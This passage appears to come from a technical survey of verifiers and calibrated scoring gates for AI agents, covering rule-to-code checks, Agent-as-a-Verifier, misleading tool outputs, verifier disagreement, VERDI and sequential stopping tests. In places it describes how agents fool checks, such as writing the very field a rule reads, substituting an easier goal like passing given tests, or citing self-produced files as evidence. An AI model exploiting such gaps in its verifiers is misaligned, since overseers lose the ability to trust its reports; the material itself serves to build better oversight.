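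Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but only between 0.20 and 0.50 on regulatory text, where the models made opposite errors. Llama-3.1 assigned 37% of the conditions that required judgment to code. GPT-4o did this with only 1%, but it sent a judge 74% of the conditions that code could settle.

On the credit agent's 73 rules, all four models tended to assign conditions to code. GPT-4o went from the most cautious model to the least, assigning 71% of the judgment conditions to code. Rhodes attributes this to wording that sounds mechanical. A rule about a field named "customer_consent_logged" looks like a simple lookup, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the lookup only returns what the agent reported.

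Agreement between models is only a partial safeguard. When all four models assigned a condition from regulatory text to code, they were right 97% of the time, but they did so for only about a fifth of the conditions that code could settle. On the credit agent's rules, they were right 83% of the time, compared with 67% for labelling everything as suitable for code.

Rhodes then had a model write each check and tested the checks. To pass, a check had to read fields that the agent can't write, give a different result when those fields changed, and give the same result when the record was reworded. This procedure admitted 20 conditions, 3 of them wrongly, while unanimous agreement admitted 41, 7 of them wrongly. The procedure is slightly more precise but leaves undone more than twice as much of the work that code could do.

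The percentages for the credit agent are based on only 24 judgment conditions. A language model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text, although the models disagreed to a similar extent on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted. Newer models may not solve the problem, since a more recent reasoning model that Rhodes added later assigned 41% of the judgment conditions in the regulatory text to code, and 92% of those in the agent's rules. Having people sort the rules once is safer when the rules are known beforehand.

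### A verifier that runs its own checks

If an agent's output is a program or a set of files, the verifier can test it directly. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among six language-model roles. One turns the agent's record into claims, another lists the conditions that each claim must meet, and a critic looks for missing or overly strict conditions. Of the other three, one proposes a way to check each condition, one runs the check, and one reviews the evidence. Ordinary code then combines the evidence into a verdict ranging from "verified" to "refuted", so no model can approve an output on its own.

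A model writes the conditions for the final output from the assignment, without access to the agent's account of its work. This prevents the agent from replacing the real goal with an easier one, such as passing the tests it was given. If a condition concerns the delivered files, the verifier has to inspect those files, because a log entry isn't sufficient evidence. Checks that crash or can't run never count in the output's favour. When a check refutes a condition, the system keeps the counterexample so that anyone can rerun it.

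Sun and colleagues tested the verifier on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. The verifier had to choose the best of five runs for each of 89 tasks. It chose a passing run for 80 tasks, but the choice only mattered for the 36 tasks where some runs had passed and others had failed. It chose a passing run for 30 of those 36. A verifier that scores the text of each run did so for 24 when it used the same underlying model, and for about 28 in its strongest published version.

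A task counted as a success if any run that tied for first place had passed. This rule may favour a system with only a few possible verdicts, which can produce many ties, over one with finely graded scores. The text-based scores for all 180 runs in the 36 tasks fell between 0.35 and 0.63, so a reject threshold of 0.70 would have discarded every run, including those that had passed.

The six failures had three causes, each affecting two tasks. The verifier accepted a wrong result because its checks relied on files the agent had produced, refuted the only correct run because it read a requirement too literally, or couldn't run the decisive check.

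In one counterexample, a program had to find the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the matching eigenvector, faster than a standard library and within a stated precision. The benchmark marked the program as correct, but the verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the answer fails the stated precision test. That matrix's entries range from about 0.5 to more than 10²³, and rounding destroys a small but necessary difference. Passing the benchmark's tests didn't show that the program was correct, because the correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size and the speed test didn't check the answers at all.

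Sun and colleagues also let an agent use the verifier while it worked. With the verifier, the agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks (63 without it), 45 of 50 computer security tasks (37 without it), and 11 of 12 hard mathematics problems (8 without it). Using the verifier made the work take about ten times as long. They ran each task only once with the verifier and once without it.

### Wrong sources and empty searches

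A verifier that works correctly can still reach a wrong verdict from misleading evidence, such as a source that looks relevant but isn't. Searches that match words are prone to returning such sources, because passages that refute a claim use much the same vocabulary as passages that support it. Goo and colleagues found that human-labelled scientific claims had almost the same word overlap with supporting passages (6.4%) as with refuting ones (5.5%). Their system therefore uses word matching only to suggest a better source for a doubtful citation, and the verifier has to read that source before the citation changes.

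An empty search result counts against a claim only if the search would probably have found evidence had the claim been true. If the verifier finds no announcement that the second-largest supplier left the market, the supplier may have stayed, or the announcement may be in a language the verifier didn't search. To judge how much an empty result means, the verifier needs to know what the search covered, and tools don't always report this.

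### Twenty documents out of 4,772

In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research agent for a historical archive at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the search tool found 4,772 matches in the database but fetched only 20, its limit. Its output began "Found 20 document(s)" and listed them without mentioning the limit. The agent couldn't see the database or the tool's code, so it could not detect that the other 4,752 were missing.

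A verifier with the same tool output can't detect them either. Jeffries wrote a false answer stating that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from 1920 and that the search had returned them all. Three verifiers from different companies all accepted it as supported. When the tool output was labeled as the first 20 of 4,772 documents, all three rejected the same answer.

The full experiment covers four kinds of omission, all based on faults in the archive's system. Besides the hidden limit on results, one tool reported searching a document's full text when it had read only the first million characters. An early draft of the same tool presented an estimated page number as exact. In the fourth case, documents and page scans were numbered separately, but the output didn't show which kind of number it gave, and an agent had already cited the wrong item as a result.

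Jeffries built ten cases of each kind and wrote two versions of every tool output, one with the omission and one with the missing information included. Three current models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) answered each version five times, giving 1,200 answers. Jeffries used eight cases to refine the grading, so the agents' error rates below come from the other 32. The last two columns show how often the three verifiers accepted ten prepared false answers of each kind.

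| What the output left out | Agents' false claims, with omission | Agents' false claims, repaired | False answers accepted, with omission | False answers accepted, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsearched text | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Further results | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Page number is an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

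The repaired wording reversed all 90 verdicts for the first three kinds. It hardly helped with the numbers, since agents still presented document numbers as scan numbers even when a label identified them. Jeffries concludes that code has to enforce this distinction, for example by rejecting a document number where a scan number belongs.

Jeffries also tested whether changing the question would help the verifiers. Two verifiers each judged 46 false answers that agents had actually written, giving 92 verdicts per question. They accepted the answer 88 times when asked whether the tool output supported it, and 90 times when asked whether it was correct. With the missing facts added, they still accepted it 56 times when asked about support, but never when asked about correctness. A verifier therefore needs both access to the facts and an instruction to judge whether the claim is true.

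These percentages don't measure how often tools mislead agents in general, because Jeffries chose cases where the fault was known to matter. The agents also received only one tool output and couldn't investigate further. Part of the improvement may come from instructions in the repaired outputs, such as a warning to confirm an estimated page number before citing it, rather than from the facts they contained.

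The faults are fairly easy to look for. Jeffries gave two coding agents a short prompt asking them to compare what each tool does with the description in its output. The agents found both faults still present in the archive's system and twelve others. The same prompt also turned up similar faults in OpenClaw and Hermes, two popular open-source agent systems. This audit has to come before calibrating a gate's verifier, because a hidden limit affects the agent and the verifier in the same way.

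### How much the choice of verifier changes the result

Verifiers also disagree when they read the same evidence. Goo and colleagues had five verifiers judge whether citations in scientific answers supported the sentences they were attached to. Four open models wrote the answers, either without retrieval or within one of two research systems. The most lenient verifier found about 3% of citations unsupported in the answers written without retrieval, and somewhat more in the others. The strictest found roughly 14% to 18%. For the same set of answers, the strictest verifier's rate was three to six times the most lenient verifier's.

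Much of the difference comes from correct citations that strict verifiers reject. On 208 scientific claims with human labels, the verifiers ranged from lenient to strict as follows:

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

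AttrScore-3B accepts nearly half of the unsupported claims, while DeBERTa-NLI catches 97% of them but also rejects 75% of the supported ones. These rates don't carry over directly to the agents' answers. At those rates, DeBERTa-NLI would have flagged at least 75% of the agents' citations, but it flagged 14% to 18%. A company therefore can't predict from one labelled dataset how strict a verifier will be on its own reports.

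The verifiers also rank citations differently, rather than only applying different thresholds to the same ranking. Goo and colleagues compared the verdicts of AttrScore-3B, DeBERTa-NLI and GPT-4o in pairs on 300 cited sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on which citations were supported was between 0.90 and 0.96, but agreement on which were unsupported was only 0.27 to 0.30. Of the citations that one verifier flagged as unsupported, another accepted 60% to 80%. If a company replaces its verifier, its reviewers may receive a similar number of claims, but many will be different ones.

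The measured rate of unsupported citations also depends on how much of each source the verifier reads. Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the beginning of each cited passage to save money inflates this rate several times over, because the supporting sentence may come later. They recommend that anyone who reports such a rate name the verifier and the procedure. Their system uses human labels to set its cutoff. These labels also allow a guarantee on the share of unsupported citations the system catches, provided that the labelled examples resemble those in use.

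## Turning a judgment into a probability

A verifier may read the evidence and conclude that a claim is supported, but a gate needs a number to compare with its thresholds. A language model can provide this number in several ways, which differ in cost and in the model access they require.

Many of these methods measure confidence in the verdict, which isn't always the same as the score. With two possible verdicts, the score equals the confidence if the verdict is "correct" and one minus the confidence if it is "wrong". For example, if the verifier is 90% sure that the claim about the supplier's departure is wrong, the score is 0.10. This conversion doesn't work for "inconclusive", because confidence that the evidence is insufficient gives little indication of whether the claim is true.

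### Five kinds of score

| Score | Formula | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | c / 100 | one call | text only |
| Probability of "yes" | P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) | one call | token probabilities |
| Expected value over a scale | Σ p(v) · φ(v) | one call | probabilities of all ratings |
| Agreement among samples | m / N | N calls | text only, with random sampling |
| Classifier on internal states | w · h + b | one call, plus training | the model's internal states |

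A stated confidence is a number c from 0 to 100 that the model writes next to its verdict. This method works with any model, but the number tends to be too high.

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability at each position in its output. If it is asked whether a claim is correct and gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90.

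This score loses its value if the model writes an analysis first, because the analysis usually determines the verdict. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that when a model gave its analysis and verdict in a structured format, at least 99.4% of the verdict tokens had probabilities above 0.999. Token probabilities are also unavailable for some models. As of March 2026, the paper reports, Anthropic's Claude models did not provide them, and OpenAI's reasoning models provided them only with reasoning switched off.

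Measuring agreement among repeated judgments requires only the model's text output. If 8 of 10 judgments call a claim correct, the score is 0.8. Ten judgments allow only eleven scores, so with an accept threshold of 0.95 the gate accepts only claims that all ten call correct. A false claim that the model calls correct every time also scores 1.0. Agreement can also be measured across repeated runs of the agent, which takes more model calls. In a medical test in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026), sixteen runs per case took 78 model calls on average.

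The fifth method uses the model's internal state h, a long list of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. A small classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained such classifiers to predict whether a verifier had picked the better of two answers. They chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score on labelled examples. These are the expected calibration errors for one verifier, Llama 70B:

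| Score | Same dataset as in training | JudgeBench (new, hard) | RewardBench (new, easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.202 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Classifier on internal states | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The classifier needs about a tenth as much computation as drawing ten samples. It does worse on RewardBench because it is too cautious there, while the verifier is right often enough to match its confidence, which is usually too high. In a gate, too much caution means more human reviews but fewer accepted errors.

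### Telling two fours apart

Suppose the verifier rates two claims from the market report on a scale from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct), and gives the five ratings these probabilities:

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales grew by 12% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 4.08 |
| Supplier left the market | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 3.30 |

The most probable rating is 4 for both claims, so a verifier that outputs only that rating can't distinguish them. The expected value is the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability. For the growth claim, this is 0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.55 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 4.08. The expected values differ because the second most probable rating is 5 for the growth claim and 3 for the departure claim.

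Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1. A rating of 4 becomes 0.75, which would send both claims to a person if the gate accepts at 0.95 and rejects below 0.70. The expected values become 0.77 and 0.58, so the growth claim still goes to a person, but the gate rejects the departure claim. However, 0.77 is a position on a rating scale, and nothing guarantees that 77% of claims with this value are correct.

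Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use this expected value to compare agents' attempts at a task. They average it over K repeated judgments and C separate criteria:

R = (1 / CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) · φ(v_g)

Here v_g is the token for rating g and φ(v_g) is its numerical value. The method was tested on attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier. Accuracy was the share of pairs in which a successful attempt scored higher than a failed attempt at the same task. It rose from 73.1% with one score token to 77.5% with 20, and from 74.7% with one judgment to 77.5% with 16. Most of the gain from adding judgments came from the first few, because averaging removes random variation but not errors that every judgment shares.

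The three criteria were whether the attempt met all requirements, whether the output had the expected format, and whether the logs showed no signs of failure. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, and averaging them raised it to 78.3%. These gains are modest, but using the expected value also removed all ties, which had affected 27% of comparisons when the verifier gave a single whole-number rating.

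Breaking a tie doesn't always put the better attempt first. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. One attempt succeeded, and another failed because the agent never compared the results properly. Kwok and colleagues had the verifier judge this pair 100 times:

| Score | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable of five ratings | 12 | 88 | 0 |
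| Expected value, five ratings | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected value, twenty ratings | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking each of the 88 ties with a coin toss would put about 56 of the 100 judgments in the right order, so the expected value contains extra information. But it also produces 31 wrong orderings, whereas the simple rating produced none.

When a model's token probabilities aren't available, Kwok and colleagues pass its written reasoning to a second model, the scorer, whose token probabilities are available. With GPT-5.5 as the reasoning model and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, accuracy on single judgments was 80.1%, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number ratings.

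These experiments measure ranking and don't compare scores with how often outputs are correct. The verifier also gets two attempts side by side, whereas a gate often has only one output.

### VERDI: signals from a single judging call

VERDI, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, takes its score from the verifier's written analysis. It needs neither token probabilities nor further calls to the model. In a single call, the verifier extracts the claims from a text, checks each against a source document and gives a verdict on the whole text. A program then reads three main signals from the analysis:

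- Step-verdict alignment is the share of intermediate conclusions that agree with the final verdict.
- Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side.
- Evidence grounding is the share of quoted text that the program can find in the source, weighted by the length of each quotation.

Suppose the verifier rejects the market report because it finds the sales and growth claims supported but the departure claim unsupported. One of the three conclusions agrees with the verdict, so the alignment is 1/3, and the margin is 2/3. If the analysis contains quotations of 10, 10 and 20 words, and the program can't find the longest one in the source, evidence grounding is 20/40, or 0.5.

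The low alignment is misleading here, because a single unsupported claim is a good reason to reject the report. *VERDI* has an example with the same pattern but gives the alignment as 2/3, which doesn't fit its own formula.

The program also records the total word count and the number of hedging words, negations and quotations. A logistic regression, a simple model fitted to labelled verdicts, weights all seven numbers and turns their weighted sum into a probability that the verdict is right.

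Qi and colleagues tested VERDI on 1,681 news summaries, 500 general claims and 500 scientific claims, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier. VERDI's ROC-AUC, which measures how well its scores separated right verdicts from wrong ones, was 0.72 on the summaries, 0.74 on the general claims and 0.91 on the scientific claims. The ROC-AUC for the verdict's token probability was 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51.

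An ROC-AUC of 0.37 means that wrong verdicts tended to have higher token probabilities than right ones. VERDI had an advantage in this comparison because its regression learned from labels whether a higher value of each signal suggests a right or wrong verdict. Reversing the token probabilities would raise the ROC-AUC from 0.37 to 0.63, still below VERDI's 0.72. But for the open model Qwen3.5-27B, reversing them would raise it from 0.325 to 0.675 on the summaries, slightly above VERDI's 0.637.

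VERDI also worked at the job site Indeed, where GPT-5.4-mini checked whether details in generated texts matched their sources. The model's verdicts were right 83.7% of the time. VERDI flagged 22.9% of them for review, including 87.7% of the wrong ones, and 97.1% of the remaining verdicts were right. It failed when the question was whether a text promised too much. With GPT-4.1-mini, its ROC-AUC on that question was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while the model's stated confidence reached 0.74.

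VERDI can't detect a misreading if the rest of the verifier's reasoning is consistent with it. Among the wrong verdicts on general claims, 59% had an alignment of at least 0.8. The fitted weights also don't always carry over to new material. The regression trained on Indeed's data had an ROC-AUC of only 0.52 on the news summaries.

### Guideline-grounded evidence accumulation

Zhang and colleagues build a score from the agent's individual steps. Their agents diagnose patients by reading the history, requesting examinations and naming a disease. The verifier then works as follows:

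1. It retrieves clinical guidelines for the diagnosis that the agent gave.
2. For each step and each guideline, it asks a language model whether the step is appropriate and consistent with the guideline. The model must answer with one token, YES or NO, and its probability of "yes", calculated as above, is the score s.
3. If there are several guidelines, it takes the average and the lowest score for each step.
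4. It converts the step scores to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and adds them up. The last step counts fully, the one before it half, the one before that a quarter, and so on.
5. A logistic regression fitted to 100 labelled runs turns the total into a probability.
6. If the probability is too uncertain, the verifier consults another guideline and also checks how well the steps fit competing diagnoses. A good fit with a competing diagnosis lowers the score.

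Suppose there is one guideline and the scores for three steps are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.95. Their log-odds are 2.20, −0.41 and 2.94, and weighting these by 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gives a total of about 3.29. Treating that total as log-odds would give a 96% chance of a correct diagnosis. If the fitted regression halves the total and subtracts 0.2, the chance is 81%.

The test used hospital records of patients with one of three abdominal diseases. For each of two open models, Zhang and colleagues evaluated 2,000 runs, half with a correct diagnosis. The following results are for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with one guideline. Each row adds one component to the row above:

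| Verifier | ROC-AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the diagnosis is correct | 0.650 | 0.372 | 0.380 |
| + record of the agent's steps | 0.694 | 0.366 | 0.372 |
| + clinical guideline | 0.794 | 0.261 | 0.270 |
| + evidence added up over steps | 0.855 | 0.223 | 0.237 |
| + fitting to labelled runs | 0.857 | 0.036 | 0.155 |

Always answering 0.50 would give a Brier score of 0.25 on these data, so the first three versions score worse than that. The guideline improves ranking the most, and fitting to labelled runs improves calibration by far the most.

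With three guidelines, ROC-AUC rises to 0.914, using an average of 14 model calls per case. Adding extra checks on uncertain cases raises it to 0.935 with about 20 calls. By comparison, agreement among sixteen runs reaches 0.837 with 78 calls. The method requires a written standard for the agent's work, which exists in medicine but may not exist for a market report.

### Recalibration on labelled examples

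If people have already established which outputs are correct, a company can use these labels to correct the verifier's scores. Platt scaling does this with a logistic curve:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b))

Here x is the raw score or, as in the example below, its log-odds. Fitting sets a and b to the values that make the observed labels most probable. If a is between 0 and 1, the curve makes confident scores less extreme.

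Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It only requires that a higher raw score never gets a lower calibrated score. It starts with the observed share of correct claims at each raw score, and wherever a share falls as the raw score rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and uses their combined share. The following invented example has 100 labelled claims at each of five raw scores:

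| Raw score | Correct out of 100 | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 84 | 0.80 | 0.835 |
| 0.95 | 83 | 0.86 | 0.835 |
| 0.99 | 95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The best-fitting Platt curve has a ≈ 0.60 and b ≈ 0.05. It maps a raw score of 0.95, which has log-odds of 2.94, to log-odds of about 1.82, or a probability of 0.86. Isotonic regression merges the groups at 0.90 and 0.95 because the 0.90 group has the higher count (84 against 83), and it gives both a probability of 167/200, or 0.835.

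After Platt scaling, a claim needs a raw score above about 0.992 to pass an accept threshold of 0.95. The calibration method can also change the gate's decision. If a claim has a raw score of 0.80, the gate sends it to human review after Platt scaling, which lowers the score to 0.71, but rejects it after isotonic regression, which lowers it to 0.68.

With only 100 claims per group, a difference of a few percentage points can be due to chance. Platt scaling estimates two numbers, so it works better with few labels, but it fits badly if the true relation has a different shape from the curve it assumes. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but with few labels it also fits the noise.

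The labelled examples should come from the same agent and the same kind of work. Zhang and colleagues fitted a verifier to their larger model's runs. When they used it on the smaller model's runs, its calibration error rose from 0.055 to 0.117. The base rate of correct runs also affects the probability. Suppose a verifier is well calibrated on a set of runs, half of which are correct, and it gives a new run a score of 0.81. If the agent is right 80% of the time in use and nothing else has changed, the chance that this run is correct is about 0.94.

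### Why recalibration cannot improve the ranking

In the table above, 83 of the 100 claims with a raw score of 0.95 are correct. Recalibration uses only the raw score, so it gives all 100 the same new value and can't separate the 17 wrong claims from the correct ones.

Calibration can't reorder claims with different scores either. ROC-AUC depends only on which of two claims scores higher, so a curve that always rises doesn't change it. Isotonic regression can lose information by creating ties, as it does here between 0.90 and 0.95. The exception is a raw score that ranks claims backwards, where Platt scaling can fit a negative a. This reverses the whole order but still can't separate claims with equal scores.

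A better ranking requires new information about each claim or output. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the guideline text with an empty placeholder and fitted the scores to labels as before, the calibration error was fairly low, at 0.092, but the ROC-AUC was only 0.63. The ROC-AUC with the full guideline was 0.86.

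## Combining scores over many claims and steps

If a report contains twenty independent claims, each with an accurate score of 0.95, the chance that all twenty are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a 95% chance that the whole report is correct, each claim needs a score of 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.9974. With 100 claims, each needs about 0.9995.

Confirming that scores this high are accurate takes a lot of labelled data. Among 1,000 labelled claims with a score of 0.9974, about three should be wrong, but there could easily be one or five by chance.

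### Bounds that hold without independence

Claims in one report are rarely independent. Suppose all twenty figures in a report come from one table, and there is a 5% chance that the agent read the table for the wrong year. The figures are then all correct or all wrong, and the report has a 95% chance of being correct. At the other extreme, suppose every report contains exactly one wrong figure among its twenty, in a random place. Each figure is still correct 95% of the time, but every report contains an error.

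These two cases are the limits of what twenty scores of 0.95 allow. For claims with probabilities pᵢ and any dependence between them,

max(0, 1 − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all correct) ≤ minᵢ pᵢ

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) proves both bounds. The upper bound holds because the claims can't all be correct more often than the least certain one is. The lower bound holds because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the claims' separate error probabilities.

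If a report makes twenty claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being correct, the error probabilities add up to 1, so the probability that all of them are correct can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. At 0.99 per claim, the range is 0.80 to 0.99, and independence would make it 0.82. Guaranteeing 95% under any dependence requires 0.9975 per claim (1 − 0.05/20), barely more than the 0.9974 required under independence. At this level, wrongly assuming independence carries little risk of accepting too many reports. The larger risk is rejecting good reports whose claims depend on the same source.

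### Product, minimum, mean and weights

The following table applies five rules to three invented reports with twenty claims each. The geometric mean is the twentieth root of the product.

| Rule | All at 0.95 | All at 0.99 | Nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Lower bound | 0 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.951 |
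| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The mean hides a single bad claim among many good ones. With an accept threshold of 0.95, the third report passes, although one of its claims is probably wrong. The mean is the expected share of correct claims, even when the claims depend on each other, so it suits a reader who wants to know how much of a report is right. Bouchard and colleagues compared whole-answer scores with the share of correct claims in each answer. The mean did best overall, and using the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. They add that the minimum may still be preferable in high-risk work, where any unsupported claim matters.

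The geometric mean is more sensitive to one low score, but it also doesn't account for the number of claims. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) combines it with a hard cutoff, so one contradicted claim flags the whole text.

The minimum score reflects only the least certain claim and does not account for how small risks add up. An output with three claims at 0.99 and an output with 200 claims at 0.99 both score 0.99. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 97% for the first output and 13% for the second.

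The product of the scores reflects small risks across many claims, but it doesn't show which claims are risky. Twenty claims at 0.95 have a product of about 0.36, and so do nineteen certain claims and one at 0.36. A reviewer has to check every claim in the first set but only one in the second, and therefore needs the separate scores as well as the product.

The product can also look well calibrated when the claim scores are much too high. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem in training a model to state its confidence in each step when only the final outcome has a label. If the model gives 80% to each of the ten steps in a wrong answer, the product is 11%, which is a reasonable score for a wrong answer even though 80% for each step is overconfident. With the minimum, the score is 11% only if the model gives at least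 one step 11%, so training pushes the model to identify the weakest step. A company that has tested only its whole-report scores therefore can't assume that a gate on single claims will work.

Weighting claims by importance is meant to keep trivial claims from deciding the result, but it hides errors in any claim wrongly considered trivial. The three claims in the market report had scores of 0.98, 0.82 and 0.40. With weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the weighted mean is 0.956, and the gate accepts the report even though the third claim, that the supplier has left the market, is probably false. If the company's decision depends on that supplier, the weights were wrong. It is safer to list the claims that the decision depends on and estimate the chance that all of them are correct. The remaining claims can pass or fail individually.

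A system can also delete weak claims, but *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) counts a response as fully supported only if every remaining claim is supported.

### The rules on real agent runs

King and colleagues tested these rules on finished agent runs. Their method starts with the claim that the agent completed its task. A language model splits this into smaller claims that should each be necessary, and together sufficient, for the original claim to be true, and attaches evidence from the record of the run. A verifier model then scores each smaller claim in a separate call, and a rule combines the scores. The comparison below uses the open model Qwen-3.8 27B as the verifier and applies each rule to the same claims and scores, from 192 runs on office tasks and 187 on programming tasks.

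| Rule | ECE, office | ROC-AUC, office | ECE, programming | ROC-AUC, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Lower bound | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The product of the scores is the best calibrated, but their minimum and mean rank the office runs slightly better. On the programming tasks, no rule ranks runs much better than guessing.

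The product's good calibration doesn't show that the claims are independent. Overlapping claims make the product too low, while overconfident claim scores make it too high. These errors may partly cancel out, in which case a better calibrated verifier could make the product worse. King and colleagues had three language models check samples of the claim lists. The models judged 77% to 97% of the sampled pairs free of overlap and contradiction, depending on the benchmark and the models used. But they considered only 42% to 64% of the claims necessary in the lists that Qwen-3.8 wrote for the office tasks. Each unnecessary claim lowers the product even though the task can succeed without it.

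In one successful run, an agent enrolled an employee in health insurance, which involved creating a case, linking a survey and sending a notification. The verifier scored the claims about these steps between 0.93 and 0.96, and the product of the scores was 0.71. Including further claims about data integrity and company policy reduced the product to 0.58. A reject threshold of 0.70 would have discarded this correct result, even though the verifier considered each of the main steps very likely correct.

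In another successful run, the agent entered a status that the system didn't allow, then corrected it. The evidence list included the mistake but not the correction, so the claim about policy compliance scored 0.10 and the product fell to 0.08. A reviewer would find the mistake quickly from the separate scores, but a gate that rejects products below 0.70 would reject the run without review.

Dependence can also be built into the calculation:

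P(all correct) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2, if claim 1 is correct) × P(claim 3, if claims 1 and 2 are correct) × …

Multiplying each claim's probability, given that the earlier claims are correct, yields the exact probability that all the claims are correct, however they depend on each other. If two figures come from the same table and the first is correct, the second is very likely correct too, so its factor is close to 1. King and colleagues describe this option but multiply the unconditional probabilities instead, because conditional probabilities require more complex questions and the verifier's answers might depend on the order of the claims.

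### Scores that arrive step by step

An agent's steps need different treatment from the claims in its final report, because the agent can correct a wrong step later. Verifiers also often estimate after each step how likely the whole run is to succeed. If such a verifier gives 0.90 after each of ten steps, multiplying the scores gives 0.35, although nothing has made success less likely. The verifier that Zhang and colleagues built for medical diagnoses adds up evidence from the steps instead, but it works only on finished runs.

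A system that checks after every step can stop a failing run early and avoid wasting work on the remaining steps. But every check is another chance to stop a good run by mistake. If each check wrongly stops 5% of good runs, and these errors are independent, ten checks stop about 40% of them.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, turn step scores into a test that limits this error over the whole run. They call the share of successful runs that the test ever stops the false alarm rate. Their test compares how probable the scores so far are in failing runs (p₀) and in successful runs (p₁):

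Mₜ = p₀(s₁, …, sₜ) / p₁(s₁, …, sₜ)

The ratio starts at 1 and rises as the scores look more like those of a failing run. The test stops the agent when the ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. For α = 0.05, the stopping threshold is 20.

For example, suppose each score is either low or high, and 60% of scores are low in failing runs, compared with 20% in successful ones. If the scores are independent, each low score multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

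| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | low | low | high | low | low |
| Ratio | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 40.5 |

The test stops this run after the fifth step. E-valuator itself doesn't assume that scores are independent, since it works with the whole sequence.

### Why the false alarm rate holds at every step

In a successful run, the next score is low with probability 0.2 and high with probability 0.8, so each step multiplies the ratio by 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 on average. The ratio's average over all successful runs therefore stays at 1, however many steps they take.

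Suppose the test freezes each run's ratio when it reaches 20. The average is still 1. If more than 5% of successful runs ever reached 20, those runs alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the average, which is impossible because no ratio is negative. So at most 5% of successful runs can ever trigger the alarm. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds even if the length of a run isn't known in advance.

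The guarantee requires the true ratio, which has to be estimated in practice. For each step, Sadhuka and colleagues fit a logistic regression to labelled runs. It estimates the probability f that a run will succeed, given its scores so far. With b for the base rate of successful runs, the estimated ratio is

Mₜ = ((1 − f) / f) · (b / (1 − b))

If 80% of runs succeed but a run's estimated chance has fallen to 40%, the ratio is 1.5 × 4 = 6.

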